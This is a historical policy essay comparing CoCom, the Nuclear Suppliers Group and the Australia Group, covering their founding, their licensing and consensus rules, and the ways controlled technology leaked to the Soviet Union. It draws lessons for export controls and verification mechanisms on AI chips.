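# How technology supplier regimes widened from a few states, and what they suggest for governing AI chips

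## What a supplier regime is and how it can leak

Export controls are laws that require a firm to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from particular buyers. One state's controls achieve little if the buyer can get the same thing from another state, so states that make or ship a sensitive technology sometimes form a supplier regime, a group that agrees on common rules for exporting it. Three such regimes began with a few members and grew: CoCom, which embargoed strategic goods to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War; the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on nuclear trade; and the Australia Group, which coordinates export licensing for ingredients and equipment used to make chemical and biological weapons.

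None of the three regimes ever included every supplier, which raises the question of whether a control on technology is worth having when only some suppliers join. That question is relevant again because of AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The United States and several partners restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, which stays outside the arrangement and makes its own chips.

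An export control that some suppliers don't join can still have an effect, though the missing suppliers limit it. The size of that limit seems to depend on the control's purpose and on how the goods get out. In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023), the historians John Krige and Mario Daniels write, "Controls are only effective if all producers of technology comply with them." They can hardly mean that an incomplete control achieves nothing, because in the same essay they expect that denying China the most sophisticated chips will probably open a wide gap between Chinese and US military capabilities, even though they thought the United States was then acting essentially alone.

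### Licences, lists and promises

Supplier regimes depend on export licensing. An exporter applies to its own government, and officials look at the buyer and the stated use before granting the licence, refusing it or attaching conditions. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out what officials should weigh, including the buyer's record, the credibility of any middlemen and the quality of export controls in the receiving country. If a trading house orders a nerve-agent ingredient and cannot produce an authenticated certificate naming the final user, that alone gives officials a reason for suspicion. In both the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the national government makes the decision, whereas CoCom's members ruled together on individual sales.

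Officials cannot examine every shipment, so regimes work from a control list of goods and technology that members agree to export only under licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two such lists. Its Trigger List covers items specially designed or prepared for nuclear work, such as reactors and enrichment plants. The other covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Before adding a dual-use item, members consider whether weapons programmes have sought it and whether controlling it is feasible, so the list always leaves out some items that a weapons programme could use.

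Most disputes over export controls concern dual-use items. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, found little debate over the munitions and nuclear materials on CoCom's lists. The disputes were over the industrial list, which included jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. A computer that schedules trains can also help design a missile, and the exporting country loses income by refusing to sell it.

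All three regimes are voluntary, and CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a consensus rule, under which a decision fails if any one member objects. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) defines consensus in CoCom as the absence of dissent, which is weaker than full support from every member. In 1977, CoCom members considered 1,087 requests to sell embargoed items and turned down 31. The United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The rule let the strictest member block sales, but it has the opposite effect on proposals to add items to the list, because one reluctant member can keep an item off.

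The no-undercut rule addresses a different weakness. Each member promises to consult another before approving a sale that the other has refused. If one Australia Group member refuses a laboratory a fermenter, and the laboratory then orders a similar one from a firm in a second member state, the second government must talk to the first before it grants a licence. The first government has no veto, so the second may still grant the licence, but it cannot do so without the first knowing.

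A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item when its likely end use is a weapons programme. For example, an ordinary industrial pump that is on no control list needs a licence once the authorities warn the seller that the buyer may want it for making chemical weapons. The Australia Group adopted both its catch-all and its no-undercut provisions in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all two years later. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) set a low threshold, under which it is enough that an item "may be" intended, even in part, for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. However, the Australia Group's no-undercut rule expressly excludes refusals under a catch-all, so if one member refuses a licence for the pump, another may sell it without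 consulting anyone.

A state can also declare that it will follow a regime's rules without being a member or having a vote. Such a state is called an adherent. In March 2023 the Australia Group had only one, Kazakhstan, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). A powerful supplier can also try to bind outsiders, whether or not they agree, through extraterritorial control, which means claiming the right to license goods made abroad because they contain its technology or were made with it. The main example is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which the United States has applied to foreign-made chips and chipmaking equipment.

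### Three regimes side by side

Each regime followed a shock. CoCom followed a series of Cold War crises, while the other two each followed a single event. The Australia Group's *History* traces the group to a United Nations finding in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had bought some of the materials through legitimate trade. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates the nuclear group's first meeting to 1975. The group also gives 1975 as the year it was created, although its membership list dates the founders' participation to 1974. The figure for the Australia Group's current size comes from the Australian Foreign Minister's *40th anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025).

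| Regime | Trigger | First meeting | Founders | Members at the end or now | Whom it aimed to deny | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | The early Cold War, including the Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic bomb | Framework agreed November 1949; at work from 1 January 1950 | 7 | 17 in 1991; ended 1994 | The Soviet Union, its allies and China | Office of Technology Assessment; National Academies; Krige and Daniels |
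| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's nuclear test, 1974 | London, 1975 | 7 | 48 | No named state; any non-nuclear-weapon state that might turn civilian supplies into weapons | Nuclear Suppliers Group; Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation |
| Australia Group | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | Brussels, June 1985 | 15, plus the European Commission | 42, plus the European Union | Chemical and later biological weapons programmes; in 1991 its official targets were Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria | Australia Group; National Academies; Australian Foreign Minister |

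### Five routes of leakage

Leakage is controlled capability that reaches a target despite the regime, by any route. Some of it is criminal, but much of it is legal.

An **exception** is a sale of a listed item that the regime itself permits. CoCom considered 1,380 such requests in 1974 and refused 12. The other sales were not necessarily harmful. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains that a member asking for an exception had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to go to military use. Exceptions are the easiest leakage to count because the regime keeps the files, so historians who rely on them will tend to overestimate how much leaked through exceptions compared with hidden routes.

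**Unlisted items.** A buyer can buy items just outside the list and do the remaining work at home. Before 1991, Iraq bought dual-use items that the nuclear guidelines did not then cover and began building the listed equipment itself. The suppliers' own account, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the United States of America* (2012), acknowledges this. It is a document of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. In the case of chips, the American firm Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Washington restricted the chip in April 2025 and by August was permitting sales again, which made the H20 much closer to an exception than an unlisted item.

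**Diversion and smuggling.** Diversion is the resale or rerouting of a lawfully exported item to a forbidden user. Smuggling is moving an item without a valid licence for the journey. Front companies are used for both, and the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up many of them. This category also includes illegal sales by a member's own firms, as when Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold milling machines to Soviet buyers. Trade figures sometimes point to these leaks. When the United States extended its chip licensing to 43 more countries in October 2023, an analyst quoted by Lind and Mastanduno noted that such countries had shown an odd jump in chip trade after years of very little.

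**Theft.** In 1963 the KGB created Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and technology. A stolen machine adds only one machine, but a stolen design can in principle yield any number of copies if the thief has the factories and engineers to use it. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union often could not absorb the technology it stole, and that China can.

**Outside supply.** The target makes equivalent goods itself or buys them from non-member states. US law has long had a test for part of this, called "foreign availability". Goods count as available if a non-US source offers them in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality to make a licence requirement ineffective. Both conditions matter for chips, since a rival may produce good chips in small numbers or mediocre ones in bulk, and neither fully replaces imports. Sweden and Switzerland, neutral countries outside CoCom, could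 supply some of the products it controlled. They cooperated with it informally and, in the Office of Technology Assessment's judgement, somewhat unpredictably.

Outside supply is the only kind of leak that follows directly from some suppliers staying out. A regime containing every maker of a technology would still grant exceptions, write imperfect lists and lose designs to spies. It would have fewer uncontrolled transit points, but goods would still be diverted inside its borders. Leakage therefore counts against starting small only to the extent that wider membership could have stopped it. Wider membership can stop only some outside supply. Recruiting Sweden would have closed off Swedish goods, but recruiting third countries doesn't stop a target from building its own factories.

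### Denying chips and verifying their use

A governed chip is an AI chip that is subject to a regime's export rules, carries a hardware-enabled mechanism, or both. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its system that lets someone verify or limit where the chip operates or what it does. For example, a chip could answer timed signals from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a fast enough reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Export rules act once, at the border, but a hardware-enabled mechanism could keep working for as long as the chip does, if its owner cannot disable it.

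Policy on such chips could serve either of two aims, which are easily confused in discussion. Denial means keeping chips from a rival, or at least delaying their arrival. Verification means being able to check how chips are used, whoever owns them. The US controls that Lind and Mastanduno describe are a denial policy, meant to preserve an American lead in turning civilian technology to military use.

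The older regimes used both tools. CoCom embargoed the goods on its main list, but members could sell goods on a lesser list if they monitored the end use and reported the sale. Verification is much more central to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Exporting an item on its Trigger List "triggers" safeguards, meaning international inspection. Since 1992, members have required any non-nuclear-weapon state that wants such items to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of the state's nuclear material and facilities, whether imported or domestic. The group says it has no mechanism for limiting supply.

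If a supplier sells ten thousand advanced chips to a Chinese data centre under licence, and every chip has a working mechanism that reports on its use, a denial policy has failed. The same sale may be the best available outcome for a verification policy, because the supplier gets information in return for something valuable. If the supplier refuses to sell and China fills the data centre with its own chips, the refusal may have delayed China and left it with worse chips, but the supplier has no mechanism inside the building and no sale to which it could attach a condition.

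This does not make verification the better aim. A buyer may take the chips and defeat the mechanism, and a supplier that knows what a rival is doing with ten thousand chips may still be unable to stop it. A mechanism inside exported chips also covers only those chips, much as safeguards on a single imported reactor do not cover the reactor next door. To match full-scope nuclear safeguards, verification would have to cover chips that China designed and made itself, and China would have to agree to that. The aims overlap in places. For instance, a location check would help enforce a denial policy by detecting diverted chips.

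The three regimes' results also can't simply be averaged, because their aims differ. The Soviet Union was CoCom's chief target but also a founder of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) records. A Western reactor component that reached Moscow without CoCom's permission was leakage from CoCom, but it broke no nuclear supply condition, because those conditions govern sales to states without nuclear weapons. The Australia Group would need a third measure, because it tries to deny supplies to weapons programmes while leaving the ordinary chemical trade alone, and its members' licensing offices are supposed to approve most of what they review.

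CoCom is therefore the closest precedent for slowing a rival power, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest for requiring inspection as a condition of supply. The Australia Group is relevant to a narrower question, whether governments with separate licensing laws can stop buyers from playing one off against another. CoCom embargoed China, the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted it in 2004, and in March 2023 it was neither a participant in the Australia Group nor an adherent.

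## How CoCom was founded, made decisions and gained members

The United States restricted its exports to the Soviet bloc before any other country agreed to do so. In December 1947 the National Security Council called for controls on goods that were scarce at home or would add to the bloc's military potential, and licensing of exports to Europe began the following March. But American firms sold the bloc fairly little. *The Consultative Group* (1955), a declassified Department of Commerce staff study, puts US exports to Eastern Europe at about $340 million in 1947 and only $6 million in 1954. Western Europe's exports to the region were $832 million in 1949 and $974 million in 1954, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. An American embargo alone would have left most of this trade untouched, and European firms could have taken many of the orders that American firms had to refuse.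 A US commission on foreign economic policy later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Japan's Postwar Economy*, that denying strategic goods to the bloc "would be of little avail" without good coordination.

On 26 March 1948 the US cabinet told officials to seek matching controls from the main alternative suppliers, in Western Europe and Canada. The officials who ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe, at first negotiated with each government separately. Britain accepted only part of what they wanted, and in early 1949 its list covered 101 of the 161 items on the main American list, according to a telegram in the State Department's *London Embassy Files*. The British also wanted to consult other countries before acting, so at their suggestion France called an informal meeting in Paris on 17 January 1949. Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium attended, and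 so did Sweden and Switzerland, which never joined CoCom.

By mid-1949 the Americans had concluded that separate talks weren't enough. In October, officials from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium met in Paris and formed the Consultative Group, in which ministers or their representatives would settle broad policy. They made it permanent in November. In January 1950 the group agreed to set up a standing Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to do the daily work. The Department of Commerce dates its first meeting to February.

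This sequence explains why some sources date CoCom to 1949 and others to 1950. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno writes that CoCom was created in 1949 and began functioning in January 1950. The Office of Technology Assessment says it started work on 1 January 1950, which looks a few weeks early. The Consultative Group later stopped meeting, and "CoCom" became the name for the whole arrangement.

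### An agreement without a treaty

Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, reports that CoCom's members never signed a founding document and recorded their procedures as footnotes to the control lists. European governments had reasons to avoid signing one. Several doubted that a peacetime embargo was legal, and some were following neutral policies that open participation would have compromised. They also expected criticism from the left at home. In the late 1970s, West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal organisation would probably collapse because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. When the United States pressed for a treaty in the 1980s, Western European delegates replied that their parliaments would not approve one.

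Because CoCom was informal, its members had no legal duty to obey its decisions, and it could not punish a member that ignored one. A government could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with a sale that the others had refused. By one State Department official's count, governments did this only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years.

The United States could apply pressure from outside the committee by threatening to withhold aid. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the bloc, but it never carried out the threat. The Act let the president continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, and a sale that CoCom had approved as an exception gave him grounds to do so. It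 is therefore hard to tell whether the threat deterred sales or American officials preferred not to use it against their allies.

Aid probably explains why states joined CoCom better than it explains why they stayed. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid it received, yet none of CoCom's fifteen members left, then or later. The Department of Commerce attributed CoCom's creation mainly to shared security aims and American persuasion, and said the Marshall Plan had made the task easier. Its officials had a reason to favour that account because they were arguing for keeping CoCom, but the members' later behaviour is consistent with it.

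### How an item went through CoCom

In the late 1970s, a member government that wanted CoCom to control a new type of computer had to submit a proposal at least four months before the next periodic review of the list. In Washington, groups of technical specialists prepared the American position. They considered who else made the computer (including communist countries), what military uses it might have, whether a buyer could learn to copy it by taking one apart, and whether a control was practicable.

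Other members could then submit counterproposals, preferably 45 to 60 days before the review opened. Delegates negotiated in Paris in two rounds under the consensus rule. If they agreed, the revised list took effect after 60 days. In the early years, when only one member objected, American negotiators isolated it so that it faced the combined judgement of all the others. The Department of Commerce says this worked in a number of cases, but not always.

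The delegates also had to decide how strictly to control computers. CoCom divided its industrial list into three parts. Members embargoed the items on List I, could sell those on List II up to a fixed quantity or value, and only had to monitor and report those on List III. Most of the difficult dual-use items, including computers, were on List I.

CoCom's decisions had no legal force until each government wrote them into its own export rules. A government could be stricter than CoCom, as the United States usually was, and officials in different countries could interpret the same list entry differently. American businessmen complained that allied governments interpreted the rules loosely. The Office of Technology Assessment often heard this complaint but found the evidence mostly circumstantial or anecdotal.

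A French firm that wanted to sell the listed computer to a Polish railway would then have asked its government to seek an exception. Delegates met weekly to consider such requests, and every government examined the machine's specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get something similar elsewhere. CoCom's rules called for an answer within 18 days. If there was no answer by then, delegates returned to the case two weeks later, and after that the requesting government could grant further extensions a week at a time.

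The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member. An exception request went first to a working group from the State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, with the CIA advising. If the group couldn't agree, the case went to more senior officials, and if they couldn't agree either, to a higher level still. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the American delegation often couldn't explain to the other members why Washington was taking so long. Some American export officials did not know that the deadlines existed.

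If nobody objected, France could license the sale. If one member objected, France was expected to refuse it, although it could ask for approval of a more limited sale, claim a national interest exception or appeal directly to allied leaders. Britain appealed to allied leaders when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. The French firm might also have needed American permission if it had obtained the computer from the United States under licence. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the United States was the only member to impose such re-export controls.

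As the leading computer maker, the United States was CoCom's strictest member but also requested the most exceptions. It filed 419 requests in 1977, nearly two-fifths of the total, and computers made up 63 per cent of the value of the exceptions CoCom approved that year. French officials concluded that commercial rivalry influenced the voting, and that a country might block a rival's sale until its own firms had an equivalent product. Raanan puts approved exceptions from 1971 to 1975 at only $590 million, less than one per cent of members' exports to the controlled countries.

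### How seven members became seventeen

The Office of Technology Assessment counts seven founders: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, and Portugal in 1952. Greece, Turkey and Japan joined in 1953, according to the same account. Japan may have joined slightly earlier, since the Department of Commerce names it among the first permanent members of a CoCom offshoot that began work in November 1952.

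CoCom then admitted nobody for about thirty years. Spain joined in 1985, and Australia became the seventeenth member in April 1989. Every member except Japan and Australia belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, but NATO members did not join CoCom automatically. Iceland was in NATO from the start and never joined CoCom, and the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* lists Spain as a NATO member that was still outside CoCom.

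Japan joined for different reasons from the European members. American forces had occupied it until 1952, and during the occupation its controls on trade with China were about as strict as America's. Afterwards it still depended on the United States for protection and had no peace treaty with the Soviet Union. Membership later proved convenient too, because if China or the Soviet Union asked for ships or machinery with an obvious military use, Japan could point to the CoCom list and refuse without seeming to favour either neighbour.

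CoCom required little work from most members. The Department of Commerce complained in 1955 that few governments kept a delegation in Paris comparable to America's and that most supplied little or no technical advice or intelligence. The United States therefore had to make most of the case for each new control.

### The stricter embargo on China

China entered the Korean War against American-led forces in late 1950. On 19 November 1952 the Consultative Group ordered the creation of a separate China Committee, known as ChinCom, which met ten days later. Its permanent members were Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States, though every CoCom member could take part in its decisions. ChinCom kept a special list of goods that members could sell to the Soviet Union but not to China. The gap between the two sets of rules became known as the "China differential". Galeev and Sastry describe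 ChinCom as a punitive response to China's part in the war, whereas CoCom was preparing for a long competition with the Soviet Union.

The China differential became harder to defend after the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953. In August 1954 CoCom cut its embargo list for the European Soviet bloc from about 260 items to about 170, but left the China controls unchanged. Japan protested that Western Europe had gained new markets while its own natural market stayed closed. Some European goods were also reaching China through Eastern Europe. A 1957 CIA paper names Britain, Japan, France and West Germany as the main sources of pressure for change, and says Norway, Denmark and Portugal also objected in principle to treating China differently.

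Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, shows one member complaining in a Commons debate in April 1957 that British exports to China had fallen behind those of Switzerland, which was outside CoCom and was supplying China with power stations. That month the United States accepted some easing of the controls on trade with China, according to *Western Trade With China* (1957), an editorial in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. But it would not accept the same rules for China as for the Soviet Union, and talks in Paris in May ended without agreement.

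On 30 May 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain, acting alone, would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc from then on. According to Hansard, he also promised licences on request for any item that Britain embargoed to China but didn't control at all for the Soviet bloc. He expected most other members to follow. The differential ended that year and ChinCom ceased to operate as a separate body, although the United States kept its own total embargo on China.

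This episode showed a limit of the consensus rule. The United States could stop the committee from agreeing to relax the China list, but it couldn't make Britain keep applying the list. Because CoCom had no treaty, blocking a relaxation was effective only while the other members were willing to comply.

American policy towards China later reversed. In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Marks writes that the United States gradually eased controls after President Nixon's visit in 1972, and clearly favoured China over the Soviet Union after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. By 1983 the United States had put China in the same broad licensing category as its Western European allies, with extra checks on sensitive goods. West German officials had feared that looser controls for China than for the Soviet Union might break CoCom up, but it survived for another decade.

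### Cooperation with states outside CoCom

Switzerland's sales to China illustrate why CoCom's members wanted help from non-members. As early as February 1951, American officials were recommending that the Consultative Group's members get outside countries to cooperate on strategic exports, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

One method was paperwork that any government could adopt. Under CoCom's transit scheme, a government blocked another member's embargoed goods from passing through its territory to the Soviet bloc unless the original exporting country had issued a certificate allowing it. By 1955 Spain, Australia, New Zealand, Peru and Bolivia had accepted the scheme, so Spain was helping to enforce CoCom's rules some thirty years before it joined. Austria and Yugoslavia had at least partly adopted a related system for confirming that imported goods had arrived and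 come under the importing country's export controls.

In the 1980s the United States sought more export controls from non-members and offered them access to technology in return. It pursued agreements with neutral European states, including Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, and with growing Asian manufacturers such as South Korea and Singapore. Under a 1985 change in American law, a non-member whose export controls were comparable in practice to CoCom's could buy American goods on the same licensing terms as a member. Such non-members would be close to what other regimes call adherents.

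The National Academies' 1987 panel report, *Balancing the National Interest*, proposed taking this further, with common controls on exports to the East and much freer trade among the countries that adopted them. The panel thought the plan would eventually need to include advanced and fast-industrialising countries outside CoCom. Because a country might profit by staying out and trading with everyone, the panel recommended that participating countries restrict their own exports to any country that refused to join. This threat would work best against a country that needed Western technology more than it needed Eastern customers.

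### How the list changed, and how CoCom ended

CoCom didn't publish its lists, so the figures below are estimates. Those up to 1976 come from *Multilateral Export Control Policy* and the last two from Raanan.

| Date | Items on the embargo list | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | The Consultative Group takes shape |
| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
| August 1954 | 170 | Revision after the Korean armistice |
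| July 1958 | 118 | European pressure for more trade |
| March 1976 | 149 | Détente, a period of calmer East-West relations |
| 1985 | 124 | Renewed tension under President Reagan |
| June 1990 | 78 | Communist governments fall in Eastern Europe |

The large changes in CoCom's controls followed the politics of the Cold War, but members also disagreed throughout about what counted as strategic. In the 1950s the Europeans accepted controls on goods of direct military importance, while the United States also wanted to control goods that supported the Soviet bloc's heavy industry. The two sides settled some changes by trading concessions. In the 1960s the allies agreed to American proposals to control computers and integrated circuits, and in return the United States agreed to drop many items that the Soviet Union had already acquired.

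The number of items on the list is a poor guide to how much the controls covered, because one entry can describe a single machine or a whole field of technology. Although American policy became much stricter between 1976 and 1985, the list got shorter, partly because the United States changed what it was trying to control.

In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel under Fred Bucy argued that export controls should focus less on finished products and more on the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. The Bucy Report, quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, defined technology as "the application of science to the manufacture of products and services." On this view, selling the Soviet Union the process for making a computer mattered more than selling it the computer. The Defense Department then drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors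 and advanced optics. In the early 1980s CoCom also shifted its emphasis towards design and manufacturing knowledge.

Krige and Daniels, in Issues in Science and Technology, trace American attempts to control know-how back to the 1940s and say that it became central to policy in the 1970s. Focusing on know-how gave the United States reasons to control more civilian technology and to press its allies to do the same. Officials can often tell whether a particular machine is going to a factory or an army, but the same manufacturing knowledge serves both. The Bucy Report even argued for controlling computers in ordinary commercial use, on the ground that they would make Soviet society better prepared to exploit advanced technology.

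By 1990 the members were cutting the list because the bloc it targeted was breaking up. Raanan suggested turning CoCom's methods against states such as Iraq, which had just invaded Kuwait, but many Western governments came to see the organisation as a Cold War leftover that hindered freer trade. CoCom's members abolished it on 31 March 1994, according to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work more than two years later.

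## What got through CoCom and what it cost

The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology CoCom controlled. It bought some with the members' permission and got the rest through spies, front companies and Western firms that broke the rules. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, American officials tried to measure these losses and the West's remaining technological lead. Most of them were also arguing for a policy, so their figures need careful reading.

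### Exceptions and other legal sales

Lind and Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that exceptions ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. That may be a little high, because the Office of Technology Assessment counted fewer than 1,400 in each of two of those years. "More than a thousand a year" is a safer estimate.

Under one of these exceptions, the Nixon administration allowed an American firm, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. Missile guidance instruments need small, very accurate bearings, and Lind and Mastanduno think the machines probably helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. A partisan column, *Exporting U.S. Technology*, claims that the Soviet Union eventually imported 164 bearing machines under a licence granted in 1972. Congress's auditors, the GAO, later reviewed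 what appears to be the same sale. They reported in *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* that some of their cases were ten years old, and that the people who knew about them were unavailable or had imperfect memories. Even when a sale had been licensed, it was hard to establish afterwards what the buyer had gained from the machines.

American exceptions also made it harder to refuse other members' requests. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too, and some governments ignored CoCom altogether.

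Other sales needed no exception because the items were not on a control list. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's public white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives the example of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips. Before 1980 the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of it, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After Western governments restricted it, Soviet buyers obtained it through diversion. Western equipment also went into the Kama River truck plant, which officials treated as non-strategic until its trucks turned up with the Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

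A lot of useful material was public, and export licensing could do little about it. The Pentagon estimated that the Soviet military programme collected roughly 100,000 documents a year and that about 90 per cent of them were unclassified. Studies by NASA and its contractors, for example, saved Soviet engineers years of work on a space shuttle very similar to the American one.

### Theft and the 75 per cent figure

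Soviet agencies often tried legal routes first. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the state committee for science and technology oversaw spending on uncontrolled Western technology for military use. If it couldn't get something openly or legally, it asked the intelligence services to get it secretly.

Soviet weapons designers sent requests for Western technology to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK), which turned them into lists of specific items, often with a budget and the name of a Western firm. In the mid-1970s, for example, the commission gave the KGB a request for technical documents on IBM's 370 computer, which the Soviets were copying for their Ryad series. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year, or roughly $1.4 billion,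 for such purchases.

The KGB's Directorate T specialised in this work. The Pentagon estimated that the directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Lind and Mastanduno's figure of a thousand KGB agents operating worldwide seems to include the officers at headquarters. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected scientific information as part of their duties. In several military industries, the GRU probably met more of the commission's requests than the KGB did.

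Western governments learned much of this from Vladimir Vetrov, code-named "Farewell," a Directorate T officer who evaluated the material that its agents sent home. In 1980 he offered French intelligence the directorate's archives (Oleson 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). Lind and Mastanduno write that the Pentagon drew on the Farewell documents for its 1985 figures, and that the United States also used them to feed the Soviets sabotaged equipment and faulty designs. The documents included the Soviets' own ratings of what they had collected. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate how much a Western document had saved them, but it thought the totals were conservative.

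In 1982 John McMahon of the CIA said that some 75 per cent of the Soviets' militarily significant Western technology came through their intelligence services. This figure covers more than theft, because McMahon included material that the services had acquired "either overtly or through typical James Bond operations." Inman (1982), in *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, gave a Senate subcommittee a figure of about 70 per cent, which covered both open and secret collection by the Soviet and East European services. Most of the remainder came from legal purchases and open publications, and only a small percentage from exchanges of scientists and students.

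The figure therefore measures who collected the technology. It doesn't measure how much they stole or what proportion of the items on CoCom's list got through. A militarily useful paper that a KGB officer picked up at a public conference would have counted just as a bribed engineer's blueprint did. "Technology" was also a broad term. A CIA definition reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (1982) ranges from scientific knowledge and know-how to critical materials, manufacturing equipment and finished products.

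Later accounts changed the figure's meaning further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* attributes about 70 per cent of the most significant items to the KGB and the GRU alone. The 1985 white paper added three more percentages, one of which is almost identical to McMahon's but measures something else.

| Share | Of what | What the share describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
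| About 75% | Militarily significant Western technology that the Soviets had | Came through Soviet intelligence services, openly or secretly | McMahon, quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* |
| About 70% | Militarily useful Western technology that the Soviets had acquired | Came through Soviet and East European intelligence services, openly or secretly | Inman |
| 60–70% | Requests on the VPK's lists that collectors fully met, 1976–80 | Met by Soviet and East European intelligence services | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
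| About 90% | The 5–10% of those met requests that the Soviets rated most significant | Met by the same services | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| About 76% | Documents and hardware that the Soviets rated most significant, from 1976 to the early 1980s | Probably under some Western control, such as an embargo or secrecy classification | Office of the Secretary of Defense |

The 76 per cent in the last row comes closest to measuring failed controls, but it includes classified documents, which CoCom had no part in protecting. McMahon and Inman also had a stake in their figures, since both were intelligence officials and attributing a large share to hostile spies strengthened the case for spending more on catching them.

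### Front companies and hired traders

The spies mostly sought single samples and documents to copy. A separate programme, run by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, bought production equipment in bulk. In one year in the early 1970s it illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon for chips, and 99 of the furnaces used to treat it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviets obtained over about a decade, including some that export controls did not cover. It also identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversion, usually without the manufacturers' knowledge.

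Independent traders did much of the work for a fee or a commission. They chose the front companies and arranged the shipping, so Soviet officials ran little legal risk. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries and met his Soviet customers in Moscow. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

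In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviets seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips. His front firms in South Africa and West Germany bought them in the United States. Galeev and Sastry write that this diversion directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design. That claim looks too strong, since Sweden and West Germany seized much of the equipment on the way.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

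In the early 1980s, two firms in CoCom countries sold controlled machinery directly to the Soviet Union. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied advanced milling machines and the computer controls that guide the cutting. A shipyard in Leningrad used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Navies find submerged submarines largely by listening for them, so the quieter propellers made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track.

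The exports went through the two countries' licensing systems under false descriptions. According to Galeev and Sastry, Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control, and Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian items as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers then updated and adjusted the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984.

Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. The French government excused the sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been in vogue at the time, and that CoCom "did not work very well." Once French firms were selling such equipment, a Japanese refusal would have protected NATO much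 less, and Toshiba would still have lost an order.

According to Lind and Mastanduno, American intelligence analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had more sophisticated propellers than any the Soviet Union had produced before. A US investigation then traced them to the two firms. The last of the software work that Galeev and Sastry describe had been done three years earlier.

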